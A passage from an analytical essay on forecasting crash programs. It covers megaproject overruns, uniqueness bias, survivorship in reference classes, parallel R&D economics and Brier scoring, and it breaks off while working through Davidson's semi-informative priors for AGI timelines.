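NASA's projects are closer to crash programs than dams are, since they depend on new technology, and their costs follow the same pattern. Prince and Smart find median cost growth of 35.1 percent, an average of 56.2 percent and a worst case of 498.3 percent. Between 12 and 15 percent of NASA and defense projects more than double in cost. One was the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA planned to launch in 1983 and launched in 1990. Its managers had counted on saving money by reusing existing hardware, which turned out to be unsuitable.

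In its own studies, NASA has blamed much the same problems in every decade since the 1970s, including vague project definitions, optimistic estimates and unachievable schedules. Prince and Smart point out that managers could bring average cost growth to about zero by adding 50 percent to every estimate. This simplest form of reference class forecasting would fix the average but would not identify which projects will double in cost.

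Other researchers disagree with Flyvbjerg about what causes overruns. According to Locatelli, Peter Love argues that optimism and deception don't fully explain them and that changes to a project's scope also matter. Other critics say that large projects should be judged over a much longer period. The Sydney Opera House, for example, would probably be judged more favorably that way. The overruns themselves are well documented, and the disputes are about their causes and the projects' benefits.

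The data have a more serious limitation for estimating how often crash programs fail. An overrun compares a plan with a result, so it can be calculated only for a project that finishes. A nuclear-powered aircraft that never flies has no completion date to compare with its schedule. Flyvbjerg's figures are good evidence that a crash program's planned dates and costs will be too optimistic, but they do not give the chance that the program will produce nothing.

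### The belief that a project has no precedent

Supporters of a crash program often say that past projects are no guide to it. Flyvbjerg calls the tendency to see one's own project as more unusual than it is "uniqueness bias", and he and his colleagues have tried to measure how much harm it does.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the managers of 219 completed computing projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger, with a margin of error from about one to nine. At the central estimate, projects with a score of 10 would overrun by about 45 points more than projects with a score of 1. Perceived uniqueness had no clear relationship with delays, although only 108 of the projects had usable schedule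 data.

In *The Uniqueness Trap*, the same researchers examined the 59 projects that scored 7 or higher and compared them with 6,219 others. All 59 had a close precedent in the same organization or industry. One manager gave the maximum score to a warehouse software installation in the Czech Republic. The company had already installed the same package in nearly 1,000 other places, but never in that country.

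It is less certain that the belief that a project is unique causes the overruns. The researchers interviewed managers after the projects had finished, and a manager who has overspent has a good reason to call the project unique. Managers also tended to see complex and politically sensitive projects as unique. The researchers report that those features did not explain the overruns on their own, but the survey was too small to rule out that difficult projects both seem unique and cost more.

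These were also computing projects, many of them routine, and none was an attempt at something nobody had done before. The fact that all 59 had precedents is no evidence that the first atomic bomb had one. But it does show that a manager's feeling of doing something new is almost no evidence that the project is new, since people feel this way even when installing warehouse software.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest splitting an unfamiliar project into parts that do have precedents. They also describe a Swedish official who asked Flyvbjerg to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power plants, for which he had no data. The official proposed using the overruns on roads and railways as a minimum, reasoning that nuclear work would be riskier, and raising the estimate as evidence came in. Forecasters could treat a crash program the same way. For example, nobody had built a plutonium factory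 before 1943, but plenty of companies had built large chemical plants in a hurry, and their delays would have given a reasonable minimum.

### Late by whose forecast?

Suppose similar projects have taken ten years, and a crash program's leaders promise to finish in four but take six. Flyvbjerg's database would list the program as 50 percent late, because it measures delay against the promised schedule. A forecast using the base rate would have been four years too long.

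The famous successes look much like this example. The Manhattan Project missed the date in the British committee's report, and Apollo missed its first target of 1967. In late 2020, American officials said they would vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. If missing a target counted as failure, all three would be failures, as would almost every large project.

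A program that beats the base rate's forecast should count as an exception to the base rate, even if it misses its planners' targets. The missed targets still matter because they show how much to discount the next plan. In the example, a forecaster who knew the ten-year base rate and how optimistic planners usually are could have predicted between four and ten years and come close.

A program can also reach its technical goal too late to serve its purpose. A German atomic bomb completed in the summer of 1945 would have been a technical success, but Germany had already surrendered in May. It therefore helps to record separately whether a program reached its technical goal, when it did so, and whether anyone still needed the result.

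Choosing the outside forecast afterwards is also risky, because a program's admirers can nearly always find a pessimist whom it proved wrong. The nuclear-powered aircraft shows the value of an early written forecast. In 1948 the AEC hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the idea. According to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a history of the program, the reviewers predicted that such an aircraft would take 15 to 20 years, until sometime between 1963 and 1968, and cost $2 billion.

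The program missed all of its own dates, but it ended in 1961, two years before the earliest date in the review and after spending about half the money. In 1959, the Defense Department's head of research had put the first flight in 1963 at the earliest, so the reviewers' forecast was still consistent with events when the government gave up. Counting the program as a case where the work took longer than 20 years would be wrong, and so would leaving it out. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event could happen.

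### The missing denominator

In Math Blog, McGowan makes a rough estimate of the failure rate for early attempts at powered flight. He counts 57 serious failed attempts in a nineteenth-century book on flying machines and concludes that more than 98 percent failed. Similar reasoning about a famous mathematical problem gives him about 99 percent. But counting every failure before the first success gives a high rate for any problem that took many attempts to solve. If the 58th attempt succeeds, the failure rate is 57 ÷ 58, or 98 percent. Like the 6 percent rate for vaccines, the figure also describes single attempts, not whole programs.

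McGowan's better argument is that such rates are risky to use because the chance of success can change suddenly. Before about 1890, engines were too heavy for their power, so even 200 attempts to fly would probably all have failed. Once a suitable engine existed, the chance rose sharply from near zero. The lack of such an engine was an obstacle shared by every attempt, like those that could have defeated every COVID-19 vaccine.

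*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop where 11 forecasters and policy experts estimated the chance that the government would lead the first project to build an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. To help them, the organizers compiled a more careful collection of past cases, with 35 American innovations in five reference classes.

| Reference class | How an innovation got onto the list | Share led by the government |
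|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many uses across the economy | 40% |
| Ambitious technologies | A serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build it | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1% of US gross domestic product | 78% |
| Past AI developments | Widely cited and historically significant | 23% |

The dataset suited the workshop, which needed to know who tends to lead important innovations. The 63 percent for ambitious technologies is the chance that the government led the project, given that the technology now exists. A forecaster judging a crash program instead needs the success rate of government programs, which is the chance that a technology will exist if the government leads a project to build it.

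The share of finished technologies that came from government programs can be very different from the success rate of those programs. Suppose that of ten finished technologies, six came from government programs and four from private inventors. If the government made 12 attempts and private inventors made 400, the government succeeded half the time and the inventors 1 percent of the time. If the government made 120 attempts and private inventors made eight, the government succeeded 5 percent of the time and the inventors half the time. A forecaster couldn't determine which case is true by studying the ten technologies, because the list is the same in both cases and omits the failed attempts.

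The megaproject class comes closest to what a forecaster needs, because projects qualify by cost, and a failure can cost as much as a success. But a high threshold can exclude failures, because governments often cancel a struggling program before it reaches the most expensive stage. A list of the costliest projects will therefore contain too many successes. In the mid-1950s, for example, the American economy produced roughly $400 billion a year, so a project would have needed to cost about $400 million a year to qualify. The nuclear-powered aircraft cost about $70 million a year on average.

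To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to select programs using only what was known when they started. They could search old budgets, laws and company announcements for every program that met a fixed definition, such as a single technical goal, a deadline, and annual spending at least three times the field's previous level. The people choosing the programs should not know how they turned out, though that is hardly possible for the famous ones. For each program, the researchers would record the following:

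| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The goal, in words that someone could check | Leaders may later redefine success |
| The promised date and cost | Shows how optimistic the plan was |
| An outside forecast from the same time, and the effort it assumed | Shows whether the program beat a base rate |
| Planned and actual spending each year | Separates programs that failed from programs that governments never fully funded |
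| Whether anyone had already demonstrated the basic principle | Separates engineering from missing science |
| The date of success or cancellation, or that work continues | Keeps unfinished programs in the count |

With these records, a researcher could estimate the share of programs that reach their goal within five, ten or twenty years, treating canceled and unfinished programs as censored where appropriate. Governments are more likely to cancel programs that are going badly, so assuming that canceled programs would have done as well as the rest would make the estimated success rate too high. It would be sensible to calculate the rate twice, once on that assumption and once counting every cancellation as a failure.

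The dataset would also need to be fairly large. If 30 out of 100 programs succeeded, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a 10 percent success rate from a 40 percent one. Finding 100 would probably mean including smaller and private programs, which resemble the Manhattan Project less. Secret programs would be the hardest to include, since a government has little reason to reveal one that failed.

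## How can a forecaster tell when a base rate will not hold?

Before setting a base rate aside, a forecaster has to judge how much of the usual time came from the difficulty of the problem and how much came from limited money and caution, both of which a crash program can change. The forecaster also has to judge whether more effort would raise the chance of success.

### What extra money can shorten

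In the early 1960s, the economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer studied how the US military developed weapons and proposed that managers can usually finish a project sooner by spending more. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) describes three ways to do this. Managers can put more people on the work, though each extra person adds less than the one before. They can start a step before the previous one has produced all its information. Or they can try several approaches at once, so that one of them succeeds as early as possible.

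Speeding up a project can save money at first, because a shorter project needs fewer months of offices and staff. Beyond some point, each month saved costs more than the last. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, was therefore partly right when he insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new coating for undersea pipes.

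| Step | Ordinary program (months) | Crash program (months) | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a promising coating | 12 | 4 | Three teams trying different formulas |
| Get permits and equipment | 14 | 4 | More staff and rush orders |
| Leave samples in seawater | 24 | 24 | Nothing |
| Build a factory | 18 | 0 | Construction during the seawater test |
| Total | 68 | 32 | |

The extra money cuts the schedule from 68 months to 32. The seawater test is a serial bottleneck that still takes 24 months, so its share of the schedule rises from 35 percent to 75 percent, and even an unlimited budget could save only another eight months. A forecaster who knew only that such coatings take 68 months would be badly wrong about the crash program, but knowing about the seawater test would let them say that no program would finish in under 24 months.

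A forecaster can ask whether a step takes as long as it does because of physical limits or because of habit, since some steps can be done faster than they appear to allow. Hot brine in a laboratory might age a marine coating in three months, but that test could replace a longer one at sea only if someone had shown that the results match. Von Braun's engineers thought they had to prove a rocket one stage at a time, until Mueller told them to fly all the stages together.

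Frederick Brooks, who had managed the writing of a large IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to coordinate grows much faster than the staff, from 45 pairs among ten people to 435 among thirty.

Brooks admitted that his law was an oversimplification. It applies best to people who join late and to work that is hard to divide. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) compares two American research programs from the Second World War that differed in how easily their work could be divided. Malaria researchers could test drugs in many separate laboratories. The parts of a radar set had to work together, so officials concentrated radar research in one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That laboratory employed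 more than 4,000 people at its peak, so a large, well-organized staff can work on a tightly connected problem.

### The case for parallel research

Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, showed in 1961 how trying several designs at once saves time. In his example, which Scherer retells, the Air Force wants a new fighter but doesn't know which design is best. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a poor design only if it finds no good one.

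With n prototypes at once, the chance of finding at least one good design is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. The rest follows from averaging over the good and bad outcomes.

| Strategy | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
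| Five at once | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second costs less than the delays and repairs it is likely to prevent. Each additional prototype saves less time, from 4.3 months for the third to 1.6 for the fifth. The total cannot fall below 40 months however many prototypes are built, because a prototype and a good design each take 20. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers found little benefit beyond three or four approaches.

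Scherer added a strategy Nelson had left out, building prototypes one after another, which is the cheapest and slowest. If most past fighters had been developed that way, the base rate would be about 66 months, and a crash program with five prototypes would finish about two years sooner without any new technology. An earlier paper, Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommends parallel work most strongly when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

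Nelson's fighter always flies eventually, so money affects only the date and the cost. Scherer also worked through a problem that might have no solution in the time allowed. Each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. The most profitable one-year plan is to run 108 experiments, which gives a 66 percent chance of success. The most profitable four-year plan allows up to 264 experiments and gives a 93 percent chance. The slower plan can include more experiments because an early success would make the later ones unnecessary. A government that didn't mind the waste could run all 264 at once, but if the budget is limited, hurrying can lower the chance of success.

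Wartime penicillin is a good example of parallel research. The officials in charge expected synthetic penicillin to be cheaper and easier to mass-produce than the natural kind, which comes from mold, and some scientists promised a synthetic version within months. The chemistry turned out to be much harder than they thought. Meanwhile, monthly output of natural penicillin grew from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. A program with a single approach might well have picked the wrong one. According to Gross and Sampat, the rivalry between the two approaches may also have caused some delay, because companies worried that a synthetic drug would make their new factories worthless.

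### Which problems respond to a concentrated effort

Daniel Sarewitz and the same Richard Nelson compared vaccination with the teaching of reading in a 2008 essay in Nature. Researchers have studied both at length. Vaccines prevent disease reliably even in a badly run health system, but no method of teaching reading has won lasting acceptance, and there is no convincing evidence that teaching has improved over a century. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes the three rules they drew from this:

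- The technology must itself contain most of what solves the problem. A vaccine does, while a reading method depends heavily on the teacher and the school.
- People must be able to agree on whether it works.
- Research should improve a standardized technique that already exists.

When a problem fails these tests, Sarewitz and Nelson think governments should describe the work as basic research that may succeed only in the long term and may well fail. That description would have fit the American war on cancer in 1971.

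The rules work less well for the atomic bomb. In early 1942 nobody had built a reactor or a bomb, so there was no standard technique to improve. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a theory to guide him, after results that came partly by chance. They think the rules are more useful for ruling out unpromising approaches than for guaranteeing good ones.

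Whether a project meets the third rule can also depend on how broadly someone describes the technology. In 1984, an optimist about an HIV vaccine could have said that vaccination was a standard technique with two centuries of success, while a pessimist could have said that nobody had a vaccine against any similar human virus.

A better test of the scientific basis is whether researchers are unsure which route will work or unsure whether any route exists. In a passage Lenfle quotes, Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the official account of the bomb, says that scientists at the start knew the main facts about fission and several possible ways to reach a chain reaction, though the subject was still "an art rather than a science" in many respects. By 1941 they had identified seven ways to separate uranium. Trying several routes at once helps a great deal when researchers have plausible routes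 but don't know which will work. Cancer researchers in 1971 had no comparable list of routes to a general cure.

Quick feedback matters because it lets researchers drop bad ideas early. Penicillin makers could measure their output every month. Malaria researchers could try drugs on animals before giving them to people, and during the war they tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. HIV vaccine researchers may wait years for the result of one trial.

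Extra effort also helps most where past delays came from caution or lack of money. American malaria research in the 1930s was disorganized and poorly funded. After the government organized and paid for it, the research moved faster in a year than in the previous ten, according to one history that Gross and Sampat cite. But chloroquine, the best new drug, arrived too late for the war. Atabrine protected soldiers instead. Companies had sold it before the war, and researchers now learned to use it safely. A forecaster could have been right that research would speed up but wrong that a new drug would be ready in time.

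### Why it helps to have one customer

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had only one customer, the government that paid for them. In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue that this makes both programs poor models for climate policy. A Moon rocket had to work a few times at almost any price, but new energy technology has to run cheaply for decades, and millions of companies and households have to be willing to replace working equipment with it. Early versions of most technologies are expensive and unreliable and improve partly through use, so a single laboratory research effort is not enough.

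Funding for energy research has also been less steady than Apollo's. In 1992 dollars, US government spending rose above $10 billion a year around 1980, when oil was expensive, then fell below $6 billion by the mid-1980s and below $4 billion in the late 1990s. Grossman, in *The Apollo fallacy and its effect on US energy policy*, says that the United States tried several Apollo-like energy programs, all of which failed at high cost because their products had to succeed in a market.

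This argument is more about whether people adopt a technology than whether engineers can build it. Japan's Fifth Generation computers worked, but few companies wanted them. A forecaster should therefore be much more willing to set aside a base rate for a first working example than one for widespread use. The exception is when a government has promised to buy the product for everyone, as several did with COVID-19 vaccines.

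The pandemic also showed that such a success can be narrow. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, point out that the United States had no equivalent of Operation Warp Speed for tests, treatments or safety in schools. They think the wartime model would not have worked well for some of these problems, because private companies and individuals had to carry out the solutions. During the war, by contrast, the armed services helped choose the research problems, tested the results and used them.

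Gross and Sampat are cautious about their own examples. The wartime research agency started more than a year before the United States entered the war, in a country whose economy was working well, and the scientific community was small enough for its leaders to know whom to hire. Much of the evidence comes from people who ran the agency, and nobody can observe how the war would have gone without it.

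### What was visible at the start

A feature helps a forecaster only if people can recognize it before they know the result. The table gives a rough judgment of what an informed person could have said near the start of each of six programs.

| Program | Known scientific basis | Clear test of success | Quick feedback | One main customer | Past delay from caution or lack of funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
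| COVID-19 vaccines, spring 2020 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, while the disease was spreading | Governments | Yes |
| Atomic bomb, early 1942 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Little history |
| Apollo, May 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War on cancer, 1971 | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Little history |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1952 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |

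The table can't show how often a given combination of features leads to success, because hindsight may have biased these judgments and the programs are famous for how they ended. It can show that some features are not enough by themselves. The nuclear-powered aircraft had a single customer and, at first, a clear goal, but it failed. The bomb succeeded even though the first usable amounts of material took years to produce.

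Anyone could have seen who the customer was and whether the goal was clear. Judging the scientific basis required an expert, and experts sometimes got it wrong, as they did with synthetic penicillin.

The cause of past delays is the hardest to judge, and probably the most neglected. A forecaster has to look at why earlier teams were slow, as Thompson did for vaccines. The history of an abandoned project can also be useful. More money would probably have helped a team that lost its funding while its results were still improving, but it might only have led to more failures if the team had stopped because it ran out of ideas.

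### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many reference classes, and each may give a different base rate. A COVID-19 vaccine, for example, belonged to the classes of vaccines, pandemic vaccines, government emergency projects and products built on unproven technology. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects nearly every theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. In his view, conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another, is the basic kind. A forecaster can estimate a vaccine's chance of success given ordinary funding, or given emergency funding, but there may be no single correct number that depends on neither.

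Making the class narrower doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining cases are more like the new one but there are far too few of them to estimate a success rate. Suppose researchers had a fair list of 100 crash programs and sorted them by the five yes-or-no features in the table. That would create 2⁵ = 32 groups, with an average of about three programs in each.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. This limits the methods' use in forecasting crash programs, which come one at a time and years apart.

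People who already disagree about a forecast tend to disagree about the reference class too. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, describes "reference class tennis", in which each side argues for including or excluding examples according to which conclusion they support. A supporter of a new program compares it to Apollo, while a critic compares it to the war on cancer.

Armstrong's solution is to find out why the pattern exists. He uses Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Governments that reward schools for higher test scores, for instance, often get higher scores without better teaching. The base rate is that such targets tend to fail, but someone who knows why they fail can also predict when they will work. A central bank can aim at a figure for the whole economy because no single factory gains by distorting it.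 In the same way, someone who knew why vaccines usually took ten years could have worked out why one might take much less.

That is the right goal, but people often think they understand a project better than they do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a RAND study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes, built by companies such as 3M and Du Pont. These companies presumably understood their chemistry, yet the plants cost more than twice the first estimates. A year after opening, about half were producing less than 75 percent of their planned output. Armstrong himself keeps the outside view as a check on human bias, and planners need that check most when they believe they understand a project.

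### Should forecasters give up the outside view?

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommends dropping the term “outside view” because people use it for too many things. His list, drawn from memory of many conversations about AI, includes extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. People then give the other methods undeserved trust because reference class forecasting has a good reputation.

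Kokotajlo is not against base rates, and says he loves reference classes, but he objects to the common practice of making one forecast from the outside view and another from the inside view, then averaging them using intuitive weights. In a critical review posted under the essay, the reviewer replies that people misuse many useful words, and that remembering to take the outside view has often improved the reviewer's own predictions. The reviewer's milder advice is to say what one means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this very sensible but still preferred his own advice.

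The more serious worry about giving up base rates is that people will replace them with wishful thinking. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report an experiment in which experienced real estate agents visited a house and estimated its value. The researchers had secretly changed the listing price by up to 11 percent in either direction. The agents' estimates moved with the listing price, though they denied that it had influenced them. A project's plan can probably influence its managers' estimates in the same way.

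This bias can also keep a forecaster from adjusting far enough from a base rate. In another experiment, people saw a number from a wheel of fortune before estimating what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 gave a median answer of 25 percent, and those who saw 65 answered 45 percent. If a meaningless number can influence estimates this way, so can "ten years" for a vaccine. The experiments are a reason to distrust small adjustments from any starting number, whether it comes from a plan or from history.

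Better evidence supports using the outside view in ordinary forecasting. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomized trial in which some volunteers in a forecasting tournament took a one-hour course on probability, common biases and the outside view. The trained volunteers then made somewhat more accurate forecasts. But the trial tested the whole course, so it doesn't show how much the outside view contributed. Most of the questions also concerned political and economic events over the next year or so, where past frequencies are usually a decent guide, and few concerned the effects of a tenfold budget increase.

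It therefore makes sense to start with a base rate and depart from it only for reasons that someone else could check, such as a completed demonstration or a list of past delays with their causes.

### A blended forecast

Suppose a government starts a crash program with a five-year deadline, and similar projects with ordinary funding have succeeded within five years 3 percent of the time. The main obstacles might be organizational, such as small budgets, slow approvals and poor coordination. If so, an informed forecaster thinks that the program has a 60 percent chance. If the obstacle is missing science, the forecaster expects the extra money to make no difference and keeps the 3 percent. With even odds between the two, the forecast is

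0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 3% = 31.5%.

The weights here are the probabilities of two claims about the world, and evidence can change them. The calculation resembles the averaging that Kokotajlo criticized, but its weights do not express how much the forecaster likes each method.

Almost all of the 31.5 percent comes from the organizational case. Doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 percent would raise the forecast only to 33 percent, while lowering the probability that the obstacles are organizational to 10 percent would reduce it to 8.7 percent. The choice of reference class may therefore affect the forecast less than any other input.

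Features of the problem can help justify the even odds. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that the obstacles are organizational, or odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then demonstrates the basic principle. If such a demonstration is four times as likely when the obstacles are organizational as when the science is missing, the odds become even, at 4 to 4. The factor of four is a judgment, because nobody has measured it. Counting several features separately can also exaggerate the evidence if they tend to occur together, as a clear test and quick feedback do.

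Progress on the program should change the forecast too. Suppose the program has an early milestone that it would reach 80 percent of the time if the obstacles were organizational and 20 percent of the time if science were missing. Reaching it raises the probability that the obstacles are organizational from 50 to 80 percent and raises the forecast to 48.6 percent. Failing to reach it lowers the forecast to 14.4 percent. This assumes that the milestone is evidence only about which kind of obstacle the program faces. An easy milestone that either kind of program would reach should hardly change the forecast.

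### When a bolder forecast pays

Whether moving away from a base rate improves accuracy depends on how often such programs succeed. Forecasting tournaments often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Raising Good Judgment's May 2020 forecast for the COVID-19 vaccines from 9 percent to 31.5 percent would have improved its expected score only if such programs succeed more than about 20 percent of the time.

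| Forecast | Score if the program succeeds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.008 |
| 31.5% | 0.469 | 0.099 |
| Effect of the bolder forecast | Better by 0.359 | Worse by 0.091 |

The vaccines arrived in time, so the bolder forecast would have scored much better. That doesn't make it a good policy, because a single success would have rewarded 90 percent even more. Over many programs with success rate p, the bolder forecast pays when

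p × 0.359 > (1 − p) × 0.091,

which is true when p is above about 20 percent. This is the midpoint between 9 and 31.5, because the Brier score favors whichever forecast is closer to the actual success rate.

Without a fair count of failed crash programs, nobody knows whether the rate is above or below 20 percent. The bolder forecast improves the average score by about 0.089 if the rate is 40 percent, but worsens it by about 0.046 if the rate is 10 percent. A forecaster who thinks these two rates are equally likely should expect to gain a little by being bolder.

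The relevant success rate is the one among programs whose forecasts the forecaster would raise to 31.5 percent. If these all have a known scientific basis, a clear goal and money already approved, more than one in five may well succeed. A forecaster who raised the forecast for every program with an ambitious deadline would include many like the nuclear-powered aircraft, and could easily score worse than one who never moved from 9 percent.

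## What do base-rate models of AI timelines say once effort is counted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers have been trying to build it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Nobody has succeeded yet, so forecasters who want a base rate for AGI have no past cases to count.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) attempts a forecast anyway. Tom Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI being developed by the end of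 2036.

Davidson's answer is about 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent. The forecast is out of date, since it uses no evidence from after 2020. But its formula is simple enough to update, and we can use it to examine how much a crash program should change a forecast of this kind.

### Laplace's rule and its first year

Davidson starts with a puzzle from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial that either succeeds or fails, and proposed the rule

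chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2).

The added numbers stop the rule from ever giving 0 or 100 percent. For AGI, each year of research can count as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 67, and so on. Over the 16 years from 2021 through 2036, these chances combine to 20 percent.

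The same rule gives absurd results for the early years. Before any trials, the chance of success is (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or 50 percent. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956.

The forecast also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With trials of one month instead of one year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99 percent, and with trials of two years it falls to 83 percent. Both problems come from the 50 percent starting point, which Laplace's rule produces by adding two imaginary attempts to build AGI, one of them successful.

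### A formula with four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success the forecaster gives to the first trial, before seeing any failures.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition says what counts as one trial, such as a year of research or a certain increase in computing power.

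Virtual successes and failures are imaginary past results that represent what the forecaster believed at the outset. One virtual success and 299 virtual failures give a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. Ten virtual successes and 2,990 virtual failures give the same probability, but real failures then lower it much less because they are a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the probability falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

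Davidson mostly uses one virtual success, partly because he finds updates of that size the most sensible. It also keeps the mathematics simple. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the next trial has a 1/(N + n) chance of success. It fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply m such fractions together. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

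chance of at least one success in m trials = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, and it gives 16 ÷ 81, or 20 percent, as before. Davidson's preferred value for N is 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16 ÷ 379 ≈ 4.2 percent.

Under the formula, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 would have implied a 25 percent chance of AGI within 100 years of 1956 and a 50 percent chance within 299 years.

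### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input. Raising it from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 12 percent, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 reduces the chance to 1.5 percent. Davidson estimates this probability from four reference classes, which he weights by judgment.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative, in Davidson's view |
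|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past examples with a median of 75 years | About 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Two in all of history, the farming and industrial revolutions | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Roughly ten attempts, with less than one success expected every 20 years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
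| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

The two upper limits work as checks. AGI would be a transformative technology, so its chance of arriving in a given year cannot exceed the chance that some transformative technology arrives that year. And if we used the same reasoning to give every ambitious project of 2020 a high annual chance of success, we would expect far more breakthroughs than actually happen.

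Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, but Davidson doubts that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The base rate is also conditional on human mathematicians doing the work, and AI has since begun to prove famous conjectures.

Davidson's supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes most of the examples in the first row. They include the atomic bomb, which he dates from 1930 to 1945; flight, from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969; the path from early DNA research to an understanding of how genes work, which took 30 years; and the rise of solar panels, which took 136 years.

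This list, like the forecasting workshop's list of 35 American innovations, includes only successes. Davidson admits this and cuts his estimate to a third to allow for the missing failures. He is right to lower it, but the size of the cut is a guess because nobody has counted the failures.

The dates also cause a problem in the opposite direction. The periods for steam power, solar panels, electricity and the internet end when the technology was already in widespread use. The steam power period runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80 percent of power in the United States. Davidson's definition of AGI requires only that it exist and cost no more than a human worker, so the median of 75 years is probably too long for AGI.

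Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and says that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. That seems fair, since the 1 in 300 is an informed judgment that draws on base rates rather than a measured frequency.

### How much 64 years of failure should count

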